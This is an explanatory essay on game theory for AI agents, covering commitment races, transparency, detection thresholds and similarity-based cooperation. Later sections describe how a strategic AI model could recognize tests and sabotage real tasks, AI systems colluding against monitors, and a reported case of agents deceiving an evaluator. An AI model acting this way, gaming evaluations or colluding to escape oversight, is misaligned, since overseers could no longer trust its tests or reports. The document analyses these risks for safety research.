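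Critch and colleagues warn that two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict defection, becoming transparent to each other could set off a self-fulfilling prophecy, as it does between two CupodBots. More verification on its own could therefore make things worse for such organizations. Critch and colleagues advise adopting a policy like DupocBot's *before* becoming transparent.

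### The race to commit first

The two people arranging a meeting would have avoided a collision if one had seen the other's program before choosing, but that order would have favoured whoever submitted first. In the Chicken table, once B sees that A has submitted a program that insists, B gets 1.5 by accommodating and 1 by insisting. So B accommodates, and A gets 2.25. Both designers can foresee this, so each has a reason to commit early, perhaps before thinking it through.

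Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who judge acts purely by their expected consequences are prone to races to commit first. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to any threat that is credible enough. A commitment can also influence an opponent before it is made. If B can predict A's commitment by studying A's code, B may adjust to it in advance. The agent that thinks less about its opponent can therefore get the better outcome.

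Racing to commit first helps A only because B gives way. If A knew that B would never accept less than an even split, a program that insists on more would get A 1 point instead of 2, and A would have no reason to submit it. But B can't deter A this way if it decides case by case. Once A has committed, B gets half a point more by giving way than by refusing, so B will give way if it considers only the consequences from that point on. A can see this in B's code, so visibility makes B easier to exploit.

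A race to commit can also end with both sides locked into incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If it takes time for one AI to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. This is arguably a gap in verification, since with instant checking one AI would win and the other would lose, but they wouldn't end up in conflict. Each AI could make its demand lapse if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one, but it might prefer a demand it can't take back if it expects its rival to exploit that clause by demanding more.

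A less drastic defence is to refuse only some of the time. Suppose B accepts A's insisting program with probability *s* and otherwise defects. A then averages 1 + 1.25*s*, which is less than the 2 it would get from an even split as long as *s* is below 0.8. If B accepts just under four times in five, A gains nothing by insisting, and B still makes most of the deals. But B can't calculate *s* without knowing what a fair split is. If A sincerely thinks it deserves 2.25, it may keep insisting, and about one deal in five will collapse.

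Updateless reasoning is the more general remedy. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before it learned what the other side had done, then follows that policy whatever it learns. It can resist a threat even after receiving it, because a policy of resisting would have made the threat pointless. This changes the agent's decision theory and deals with the weakness that A exploited in B.

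Updateless reasoning has its own problems. The best policy depends on the agent's starting beliefs, so two updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose conflicting policies, and neither will back down when they meet. Each agent also has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy, which brings back the pressure to hurry. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore treats a resolution to reason updatelessly as another commitment.

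Optimists have argued that very capable systems would find a way to avoid the problem. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. This left the more modest claim that, if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposal could keep the overlap from leading to disaster.

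### Making a clash cheaper

If the parties can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they can try to make one less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets a commission whose judgment it trusts decide whether to send an army to demand the desert. If both commissions send one, the countries fight and each gets −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1.

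The two parliaments could instead tell their commissions not to raise an army and to decide only whether the country's leader should go and claim the desert. If both leaders claim it, no war follows and each country gets 1, but the parliaments tell the commissions to treat that outcome as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should bargain as they would have under the threat of war.

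In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country averages 0.75. The new instructions raise that to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because neither country ends up worse off whatever the commissions do. A change with this property is a safe Pareto improvement. ("Pareto" here just means that nobody loses.)

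The scheme still depends on verification, because each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. A country that disarms alone gets −5. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study some versions that rely on commitments the parties can check afterwards and others in which players credibly reveal how they would have played by default. Deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be done efficiently in some of these settings but is NP-hard in others.

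Safety also rules out some attractive deals. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a game in which the delegates might end up at 4 and 0 half the time and at 0 and 4 the other half, for an average of 2 each. An outcome worth 3 to both is available, but moving there would always leave the winner one point worse off, so no safe improvement can reach an average of 3 each. And when several safe improvements exist, the players may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever one the other side demands, since avoiding conflict on the other side's terms is usually better than fighting over the terms.

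DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when self-interested designers would agree to this. Each of their programs has a default plan. If the defaults conflict, the programs renegotiate by switching to a better outcome that is acceptable to both. In the meeting example, programs with the defaults "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" would switch to slot 3, and each person would get 1 instead of 0.

They prove that, given certain beliefs, a designer never does worse by being willing to fall back this far. Each player is guaranteed at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example that is 1, which is also what a player gets by conceding completely. A rival gains nothing by pushing a player into a fallback that is no better for the rival than a full concession. They also show that rational play can't guarantee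 more than this in general. So even with perfect transparency and a remedy designed for this problem, the two people are guaranteed only 2 points between them, when either slot 1 or slot 2 would have given them 4.

Even this requires designers to be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists that assumption among its open problems, along with the assumption that everyone commits at the same time. It also worries that a safe improvement could lead to larger demands. An AI that would have asked for 50% if conflict were dangerous might ask for 60% once it knows that the improvement will make conflict less harmful. Its rival can foresee this and refuse to take part. For the same reason, the improvement may have to be in place before the parties settle on their demands, which again gives them a reason to act early.

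### Facts that the code doesn't contain

A program's text may reveal how it will bargain without revealing what its owner knows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that offers to divide some territory with a neighbour without knowing how strong the neighbour's army is. If the country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a stingy offer, and the neighbour goes to war if its army is in fact strong.

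The neighbour could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places contains its weak point. A surprise attack is worth the risk only if the first country knows where that point is. So the strong neighbour keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight a war that a reliable count of soldiers would have prevented.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses private information only to a counterpart whose own device is committed to the agreed plan. The neighbour would show everything, but only to a rival that has bound itself not to attack. Such devices make every feasible set of payoffs an equilibrium, including all the efficient ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure under punishment. This works only if disclosure is truthful, so the devices also rely on verification. The result is another folk theorem, so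 the countries still have to choose among many possible deals.

### Is any of this a failure of decision theory?

The commitment race is the strongest candidate for a problem of decision theory rather than verification. An agent that gives in to any threat it can see is ignoring the fact that how other agents treat it depends on how it makes decisions, and better verification doesn't correct that error.

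Better reasoning could also help in the meeting example, if the two people know that they think alike. Each could then see that if they decide to insist, the other will too, and both will get 0. They would do better to let a public coin toss choose between slots 1 and 2, which is worth 2 to each on average. But this argument relies on their positions mirroring each other. When the parties are in different positions, thinking alike doesn't tell them how to divide the gains.

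The programs were mismatched because their designers had not coordinated beforehand. A short conversation would have fixed PrudentBot's threshold, and nobody who knew that the other side was submitting DupocBot would choose CupodBot. DiGiovanni and colleagues find a similar case in their own scheme, where the two programs need a common rule for picking one of the outcomes that both accept. Either designer can adjust to the other's rule without losing anything, so they only have to agree on one, as they would on a programming language.

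One reasonable objection is that people with a stake in the result do talk beforehand, and that these examples look bad only because the theory forbids it. This is right for coordination problems but only partly right for bargaining, where each side also has a motive to use the conversation to hold out for a better deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite an earlier result by Rabin on talks before a game. If the players know each other's strategies exactly, talking guarantees each of them at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, which is the same floor that renegotiation guarantees. If they may be mistaken about each other, talking doesn't guarantee even that.

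A shared standard of fairness would help more. In a symmetric game an even split stands out, so Oesterheld and Conitzer expect players to converge on a symmetric safe improvement. Asymmetric cases are harder. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

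Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing 10 units of computing power, of which A could use all 10 and B at most 5, and each gets nothing if they fight. The Nash bargaining solution gives them 5 units each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, two thirds of what each could use. If A has bound itself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, their claims add up to 11⅔ units, and each sees the other's claim as unfair. Reading each other's code would only confirm this. Their designers could have prevented the fight by agreeing on either formula in advance, but the choice would have changed each system's share by 1⅔ units.

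## How much does each side need to see?

Few real parties will ever read all of each other's code. A developer may let outsiders query its model without showing them the weights, and two AI agents may know only that they come from the same company. Cooperation can still be worthwhile if each side is likely enough to detect a planned defection in time.

### The smallest check that works

Let *T* be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose A submits a program that defects. With probability *q*, B's program detects this before play and defects too, so A gets *P*. Otherwise B's program cooperates and A gets *T*. A's average is *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*, and A does at least as well by cooperating if that average is no more than *R*. This is the case when

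*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what A gains from a defection that B misses. The denominator is how much worse off A is if B catches the defection than if B misses it. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2, so A gains nothing by defecting even if B's check misses half of all defectors.

Each player's threshold depends on its own payoffs, so the side with more to gain from cheating needs closer monitoring. If mutual cooperation is worth 10 to a player and an undetected defection 11, with *P* still at 1, a one in ten chance of detection is enough. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 but an undetected defection is worth 101, perhaps because the winner of an AI race takes nearly everything, the check has to catch 99 defectors in 100.

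B's check will also sometimes flag an honest program. Suppose each program wrongly flags an honest counterpart 10% of the time, independently of the other, and defects when it does. Two honest programs then both cooperate 81% of the time, and A gets 2. In 9% of cases only A's program wrongly flags the other, and A gets 3. In another 9% only B's program does, and A gets 0. In the last 1% both do, and A gets 1. A's average is 1.90. A defector averages 3 − 2*q*, so *q* now has to reach 0.55 for honesty to do as well as defection.

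More generally, a false-alarm rate of *f* lowers the value of mutual honesty to 2 − *f* and raises the threshold to (1 + *f*)/2. This matters when someone combines several weak checks to make a good one. Suppose a single check catches 30% of defectors and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs. Two independent checks together catch 51%, which would be enough if there were no false alarms, but they also flag almost 10% of honest programs, so they need to catch about 55%. Three checks catch 66% and need to catch 57%, so three are enough.

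False alarms also give B a way to disguise cheating. B gains a point whenever its program defects on a cooperator, so it has a motive to install a detector that produces too many false alarms and then blame the detector. A therefore has to examine B's detector as well as B's intentions.

### Who believes what

The threshold applies to A's own estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this to explain why people often cooperate in anonymous, one-off experiments where nobody could detect their plans. Other people can often read our intentions in daily life, and the paper suggests that we carry that expectation into the laboratory. It cites experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could spot their lies. A person who overestimates *q* may cooperate when the true value is close to 0, but an AI system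 with accurate beliefs would not make that mistake.

Capraro and Halpern also allow for doubt about the other player. Suppose A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *β* unless it detects a defection. With the payoffs used here, *q* × *β* must then exceed 1/2, so if *β* is 0.8, *q* must exceed 0.625. If *β* is one half or less, no check on A is good enough, because B is so likely to defect anyway that A has too little to lose. So B's check on A can work only if A also has some reason to trust B.

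The philosopher David Gauthier made an older version of the argument. He held that it is rational to be someone who cooperates with those who would cooperate in return, as long as people can see each other's intentions well enough. He called people whose intentions are completely visible "transparent". Real people are at best "translucent", though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, firms and countries may be easier to read because they often have to deliberate in public.

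In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) extended Gauthier's model to cover players who cooperate with a cheat by accident, but still found Gauthier's argument defective as an account of strategic choice. He thought it arguably works only for a single newcomer among people who follow simple rules, not for rational players who are all choosing their strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention once the player would do better by ignoring it.

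### Programs that act on beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues modeled partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A "transparency map" specifies which belief each opposing program produces. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing about each other and the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is equivalent to one with fully readable code when the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty.

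DupocBot, the program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, needs a new rule in this setting. It now looks for a proof of cooperation for each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds one. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution.

Suppose DupocBot assigns a 70% probability to its opponent being another DupocBot and 30% to its being an unconditional defector. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can be exploited. If it also forms the 70–30 belief when it faces the defector, then with a caution of 0.6 it cooperates and gets 0.

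Other kinds of partial information can work too. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that a single number measuring how alike two programs are can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to each other's code.

### Changes that nobody can see

In this model, a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its program's move without changing what the other player observes. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, there is a substitute program that makes that move given that belief and looks the same to the other player.

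This definition explains the theorem mentioned earlier, that only the original game's equilibria survive when both players can deviate unseen. If both programs cooperate, A can swap its own for a lookalike that defects. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and A gains a point. The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could do better by changing only its own move. (The theorem covers players who each pick one program, without randomizing among several.)

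Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version of their result, in which a player whose deviations can't be detected always makes its best reply to the other's move. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is always to defect. If A's deviations can't be detected, A defects and B does best to defect too, so opening only B to inspection gains nothing.

How much the players disclose does not affect this result. A could reveal who developed its system, how large it is and nine tenths of its code, and B would still learn nothing useful if the last tenth could reverse the system's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to Holmström's 1979 result about employment contracts, in which an extra signal can improve a contract only if it carries information about what the employee did.

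### Tests that a system can recognize

In black-box testing, B runs A's system on a set of inputs and watches the results without looking inside. Duclaux and colleagues point out that A can then change what the system does on every other input without B noticing. Like simulation, testing deters cheating only if the system cannot distinguish a test from the real interaction. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not meet this condition, because their software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

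*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example in which a company tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times. If the company never catches the assistant writing insecure code, it uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. At the start, the company sees a 50% chance that the assistant is aligned, meaning that it aims to write secure code, and a 50% chance that it would prefer to sabotage real tasks.

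If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks at random, a clean record on 1,000 test tasks would leave odds of less than 1 in 20,000 that the assistant was misaligned. But an assistant that reasons strategically and recognizes tests would behave well on all 1,000 and sabotage tasks later, so a clean record would be no evidence that it was aligned.

If the assistant can't tell tests from real tasks and gets nothing out of honest work, its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has about a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it sabotages about ten real tasks. Realistic tests therefore catch most misaligned assistants and limit how much the others sabotage.

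Testing is easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because honest behaviour earns a player something. A single test is enough if it looks exactly like the real game to the agent. Suppose A runs B's agent once on such a test, and cooperates only if the agent does. If the agent defects with probability *p* each time, B averages 2 − *p*, so B does best with an agent that never defects.

Suppose one real game in ten contains a sign that no test could reproduce. B can submit an agent that defects only when it sees the sign. The agent passes every test, however many A runs, and B averages 2.10. If both sides do this, each averages 1.90, so most of the gains from cooperation survive. This is reassuring only if all the games have similar stakes. The situation that is hardest to imitate in a test may well be the one with the highest stakes, such as an agent gaining control of a real data centre.

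Kovařík and colleagues find the same pattern in their example. If real tasks often contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, the assistant can wait for one before misbehaving, and extra tests make no difference. If the signs appear mostly in tests, an input without one is probably a real task, so the assistant may misbehave when it sees no sign. Some unmarked inputs will still be tests, so adding tests raises the company's chance of catching it. They also warn that the assistant could do harm that the company fails to recognize as harm, which no number of tests would reveal.

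### Raising transparency step by step

Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs to see how cooperation changes between the two extremes. The programs were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate their opponent to see how it treats others. The experiments used a payoff of 0 instead of 1 for mutual defection and −1 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector, which lowers the detection threshold from 1/2 to 1/3.

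Each program's belief gave the most weight to programs that resembled its real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the textual measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. They defined transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight programs takes three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of one third gives about as much information as one answer.

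They raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and listed all the equilibria at each step. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Textual signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
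| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shift to cooperation is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even at full transparency, but no population above the threshold ended there. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

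A transparency of 0.48 doesn't mean that programs detected 48% of defectors. The result in the last row follows partly from the formula for beliefs, which gives every program on the list a nonzero probability until transparency is complete, so a program that requires certainty can't reach it before then.

The results of two match-ups depend on the open question about proof lengths, and the table assumes one answer. If the other answer is correct, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear and disappear at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

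A larger limitation is that the players could choose only from these eight programs, none of which is a defector in disguise. A real cheat would write a defector whose code looks like DupocBot's, which would make the textual signal of little use. The thresholds probably describe how much transparency agents need when no agent disguises its code.

### Learning to respond

Today's AI agents get most of their behaviour from training rather than from written rules. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) examines when selfish learning leads to cooperation if each agent responds to the other's internal settings. In the model, each player chooses one number, *θ*. A's agent cooperates with probability σ(*θ*<sub>A</sub> + *γθ*<sub>B</sub>), where the S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability, and B's agent does the same with the two numbers swapped. The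 coupling *γ* measures how strongly each agent responds to the other player's number, with 0 meaning no response.

Each player adjusts its own number in small steps, in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Suppose both agents start at even odds of cooperating. If A raises its number slightly, its own agent becomes more likely to cooperate by *δ*, and B's agent by *γδ*. With the payoffs used here, A loses *δ* points from its own agent's extra cooperation and gains 2*γδ* points from that of B's agent, so A gains overall if *γ* is above 1/2. The general threshold is (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*), where *S* is the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

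This matches the detection threshold because A loses one point by cooperating and gains two if B cooperates, so B's response has to be at least half as large as A's change. With other payoffs, the two thresholds can differ. Todorov and colleagues mostly used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which the coupling threshold is 3/7 and the detection threshold is still 1/2.

Passing the coupling threshold starts learning in the right direction, but it doesn't make the result stable. Suppose the numbers can range from −5 to 5 and *γ* is 0.7. If both players are at 5, both agents almost always cooperate and each player gets about 2. If A drops to −5, its agent cooperates 18% of the time while B's still cooperates 82% of the time, and A gets about 2.45. A player who only takes small steps would never find this deviation, but one who considers a large jump would. Todorov and colleagues found the same weakness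 at 0.7 with their own payoffs, but full cooperation was an equilibrium at 1.5.

A coupling of 1.5 is a demanding requirement, since each agent then gives the other player's number more weight than its own player's. Someone also has to build the agent to reciprocate, which visibility alone does not ensure. When Todorov and colleagues let the players learn how strongly to respond, those that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached cooperation, but those that started with no response did not reliably reach it. Every player in the model has full access to the other's settings, so better verification would not have helped. The learners often failed to use the information they had, which is evidence that reasoning can be the bottleneck.

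### The cost of letting AI systems see each other

Duclaux and colleagues present their results as a warning, because several methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on the systems checking one another and fail if they collude. In debate, two systems argue against each other, and in oversight, one system monitors another's work.

Suppose two AI systems each know of the other's misconduct and face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which staying silent is cooperating and reporting is defecting. Cooperation here means collusion against the people in charge, who want each system's chance of foreseeing a report to stay below one half.

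The detection formula suggests that a designer could make collusion harder to sustain by raising the reward for reporting a silent partner. Raising it from 3 to 11 raises the threshold from 1/2 to 9/10. Adding noise to what the systems learn about each other also makes collusion harder, because it causes false alarms. Duclaux and colleagues focus on this information, treating what each system can learn about the other as something the designer controls. That control is limited, because two copies of one model already know a great deal about each other.

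Duclaux and colleagues cite as motivation the reports that OpenAI and the evaluation group METR published in August 2026 about an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By their account, agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The incident is a case of collusion, but it doesn't establish that transparency caused it. Duclaux and colleagues expect their result for toy programs to hold for leading language models too, but they have not tested this.

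In principle, people can inspect two AI systems without letting either system inspect the other. This works when one developer runs both and wants them to keep each other honest. It is harder for two rival developers who want their agents to make binding deals, because the evidence that makes such deals possible would also help the agents collude against both developers.

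## Can the right decision theory make checking unnecessary?

In what philosophers call the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an AI agent can't see the other player's code or test its behaviour, but knows that the other player is an exact copy of itself. This is the best case for the view that good reasoning can replace inspection, because the agent seems to have grounds for cooperating without learning anything more.

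### The argument from a twin

The argument for cooperating has four steps.

1. B decides as A does, because it runs the same procedure on the same inputs.
2. So A's choice is evidence of B's choice, or even fixes it.
3. So A should compare only the outcomes in which both make the same move.
4. Mutual cooperation pays A 2 and mutual defection pays it 1, so A cooperates.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made an early version of this argument in the 1980s and called it superrationality. His players are rational, know that the others are rational too, and face the same problem from the same position, but they need not be copies of each other. If the problem has one right answer, they will all find it, so each can ask which answer would be best if everybody gave it.

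Hofstadter's version therefore applies to more players, but it is easier to reject. Someone who accepts the dominance argument also expects all rational players to make the same choice, but expects that choice to be defection. Two such players can be exactly alike, know it and predict each other perfectly, and still get 1 each. So being alike doesn't produce cooperation unless both players also accept that their choices are linked in the way step 2 describes.

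### Does A's choice settle B's?

A causal decision theorist accepts step 1 but rejects the use of step 2. A's choice may be strong evidence about B's, but it has no effect on B, which is running on another computer. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by defecting. On this view, step 3 is wrong to leave out the comparisons that hold B's choice fixed.

Acting on a correlation can be silly. A woman who takes her umbrella only when the forecast is bad can't keep the day dry by leaving it at home. An evidential decision theorist can agree, because once the woman has seen the forecast, her choice gives her no further evidence about the weather. In the twin case, however, A's choice remains evidence about B's move unless A learns beforehand what B will do, because B's move comes out of the same deliberation that A hasn't finished yet.

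Evidential reasoners can also point out that they earn 2 against their copies, while causal reasoners earn 1 against theirs. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that neither causal reasoner could have earned more against its partner by changing only its own move.

The functional reply makes the stronger claim that B's move can't stay fixed while A's changes. Imagining otherwise is like imagining two identical calculators that show different answers to the same sum. This justifies the stronger wording of step 2, that A's choice *fixes* B's. But the reply requires an account of when two programs count as running the same computation. Whether they do is obvious for exact copies and much less so for programs that are merely similar.

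### Agents that are only partly alike

Most agents that meet will not be exact copies. They may share a base model but have different instructions, or come from developers who trained them on overlapping data. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to such cases with a number *b*, the probability that if one player changed its choice, the other would change in the same way.

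Suppose all the players follow the same strategy, and one of them considers switching to another. It assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise keep the current strategy. If it expects no switch to raise its payoff, the shared strategy is a *similarity equilibrium*. This is a Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, and whichever shared strategy gives the players the highest payoff when *b* is 1.

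Suppose A and B both plan to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A considers defecting. If A defects, B defects too with probability *b*. A gets 1 if B defects and 3 if B cooperates. A's average payoff from defecting is 3 − 2*b*, which is no better than the 2 it gets if both cooperate, as long as *b* is at least 1/2.

Now suppose both plan to defect and A considers cooperating. A gets 2 if B switches too and 0 if B doesn't, for an average of 2*b*. When *b* is above 1/2, that is more than the 1 A would get by defecting. So cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and defection is the only one when *b* is below 1/2.

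Reading each other's code doesn't rule out mutual defection in this way. Similarity also helps with the game of Chicken between insisting and accommodating programs. Suppose both sides accommodate and one considers insisting one time in a hundred. It gains a quarter of a point when it insists alone and loses half a point when the other side insists. If the other side is at least half as likely to start insisting too, the change doesn't raise its average score. So two sides that are similar enough and reason this way settle on the even split.

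Deciding alike doesn't always mean cooperating. In the AI race from the last section, mutual cooperation is worth 2 and an undetected defection 101. Two exact copies would do best if each tossed its own coin and defected on heads. Half the time, exactly one would defect and get 101, and each copy would average 26.

### The same threshold for a different reason

With general payoffs, A's average from defecting is *bP* + (1 − *b*)*T*, and A has no reason to defect when

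*b* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

This is the formula for the chance of detection in the last section, with *b* in place of *q*.

The match is exact unless a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The detection threshold is then 1/2, but mutual cooperation is a similarity equilibrium only at 2/3 or above. Below 2/3, a player can gain by defecting a small fraction of the time.

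The two numbers also measure different things.

| | Detection (*q*) | Similarity (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | The chance that B's program spots A's planned defection and defects in response | The chance that B switches too if A does |
| **How B's move depends on A's** | A's plan causes B's response | Both moves come from similar reasoning |
| **Can a causal reasoner cooperate above the threshold?** | Yes | No, as long as it sees the similarity as mere correlation |
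| **With the payoffs used here, is mutual defection still an equilibrium above it?** | Yes | No |

B can raise *q* by installing a better detector, and this will influence A whatever decision theory A follows. B can't easily raise *b*, because it depends on how both agents came to reason as they do. Even if *b* were 1, it wouldn't influence A if A reasons causally.

A record of past agreement is also a poor measure of *b*. Suppose A and B each cooperate one time in ten, at random and independently. Their moves match 82% of the time, but *b* is 0 because A's choice gives no evidence about B's. An evidential reasoner cooperates only if B's chance of cooperating is at least 50 percentage points higher when A cooperates than when A defects. Two agents that nearly always defect could match almost every time and still be far below that threshold.

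### Likeness also has to be checked

The argument assumes that A knows how similar B is, but A usually has to find this out. If A cooperates with any agent it believes to be similar, B can earn 3 by appearing similar and defecting. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated similarity scores to manipulate deployed agents, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify.

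Even if two agents truthfully say they use the same model, they may not make the same decisions. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies would need the same base model, the same numerical compression of its weights, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. A developer could change only the instructions, adding one line that tells the agent to defect in important deals. The agent would still answer almost every test question as before. Adding that line is an undetectable deviation of the kind that rules out cooperation in the model of Duclaux and colleagues.

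Small differences in reasoning also matter because they can let one agent exploit the other. Suppose A concludes that B reasons as it does and will therefore cooperate. A might then take one further step and defect, to get 3. If B is an exact copy, it will defect too, and A won't get the 3. But if B is otherwise similar and stops one step earlier, it will cooperate and lose. So the two agents have to reason alike to the end of their deliberation, which is the part an outsider is least able to observe.

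Developers can't avoid the need for checking by choosing a good decision theory for their agents, because each developer also decides whether to alter the agent it sends. Dai made this argument against Yudkowsky. A developer that reasons causally will send a defector disguised as a cooperator if it can. The argument for cooperating with a twin could apply to the developers themselves, but two rival companies are much less alike than two copies of one program, and each knows less about how the other decides.

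A company that runs both agents knows what it deployed, so it can truthfully tell each agent that the other is a copy with the same instructions. If the agents accept step 2 and believe the company, they can cooperate without examining each other. They still depend on evidence that they are similar, but it comes from the company rather than from an agent that would benefit from faking it.

### Cooperating on a noisy signal

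Strangers might be able to cooperate with only a rough measure of how alike they are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two players submit policies, and each policy receives a noisy score for how differently the two make the present decision. In the simplest version, each policy consists of a threshold, and it cooperates if its score is no higher than that threshold. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy.

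If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, the score never exceeds 1, and both policies always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1.

- A's policy cooperates when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time.
- B's policy cooperates when 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time.

A defects 20% of the time, which gains it 0.2 points on average. B defects 10% of the time, and A loses 2 points each time B does, or 0.2 on average. With the payoffs used here, A breaks even because B's response is half as large as A's change. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 points and exploiting a cooperator 4, A would lose 0.1 points on average.

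The kind of noise matters. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, then with the payoffs used here, equilibrium thresholds can't be higher than the middle of the curve. The policies then cooperate at most half the time, and each player gets an average payoff of at most 1.5.

This answers part of the objection about faking. Neither side needs to read the other's code, and changing a policy to make it defect more often also raises the score, even if the noise hides the change in any single game. The players don't need an unusual decision theory either. A's lower threshold *causes* B's policy to receive a higher score, so this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the people who submit the policies.

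But for the same reason, the result supports the verification view more than the decision-theory view. The score has to come from a credible source, for example a mediator both sides trust or a shared code base both can see. If B can submit a defector that scores as a near-copy of A, the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

The choice of similarity measure also affects which deal the players reach. Some measures support lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating and getting a payoff of 1.33 while the other cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 2.33. Under a few natural conditions, including that a policy counts as most similar to its own copy, the Prisoner's Dilemma has a unique best equilibrium, and it gives both players the same payoff. A sensible measure can therefore settle the bargaining problem that full transparency leaves open.

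Players may still fail to find that equilibrium. When two randomly initialized neural networks learned by repeatedly adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when each had first been trained to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random policies.

### Agents that predict themselves

If evidential reasoning followed from something that capable agents do anyway, designers wouldn't have to choose it for them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues tried to derive it from self-prediction in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Standard theories of learning treat an agent's way of choosing as outside the world that the agent predicts. The paper's "embedded" agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and hold beliefs about whole worlds that include themselves.

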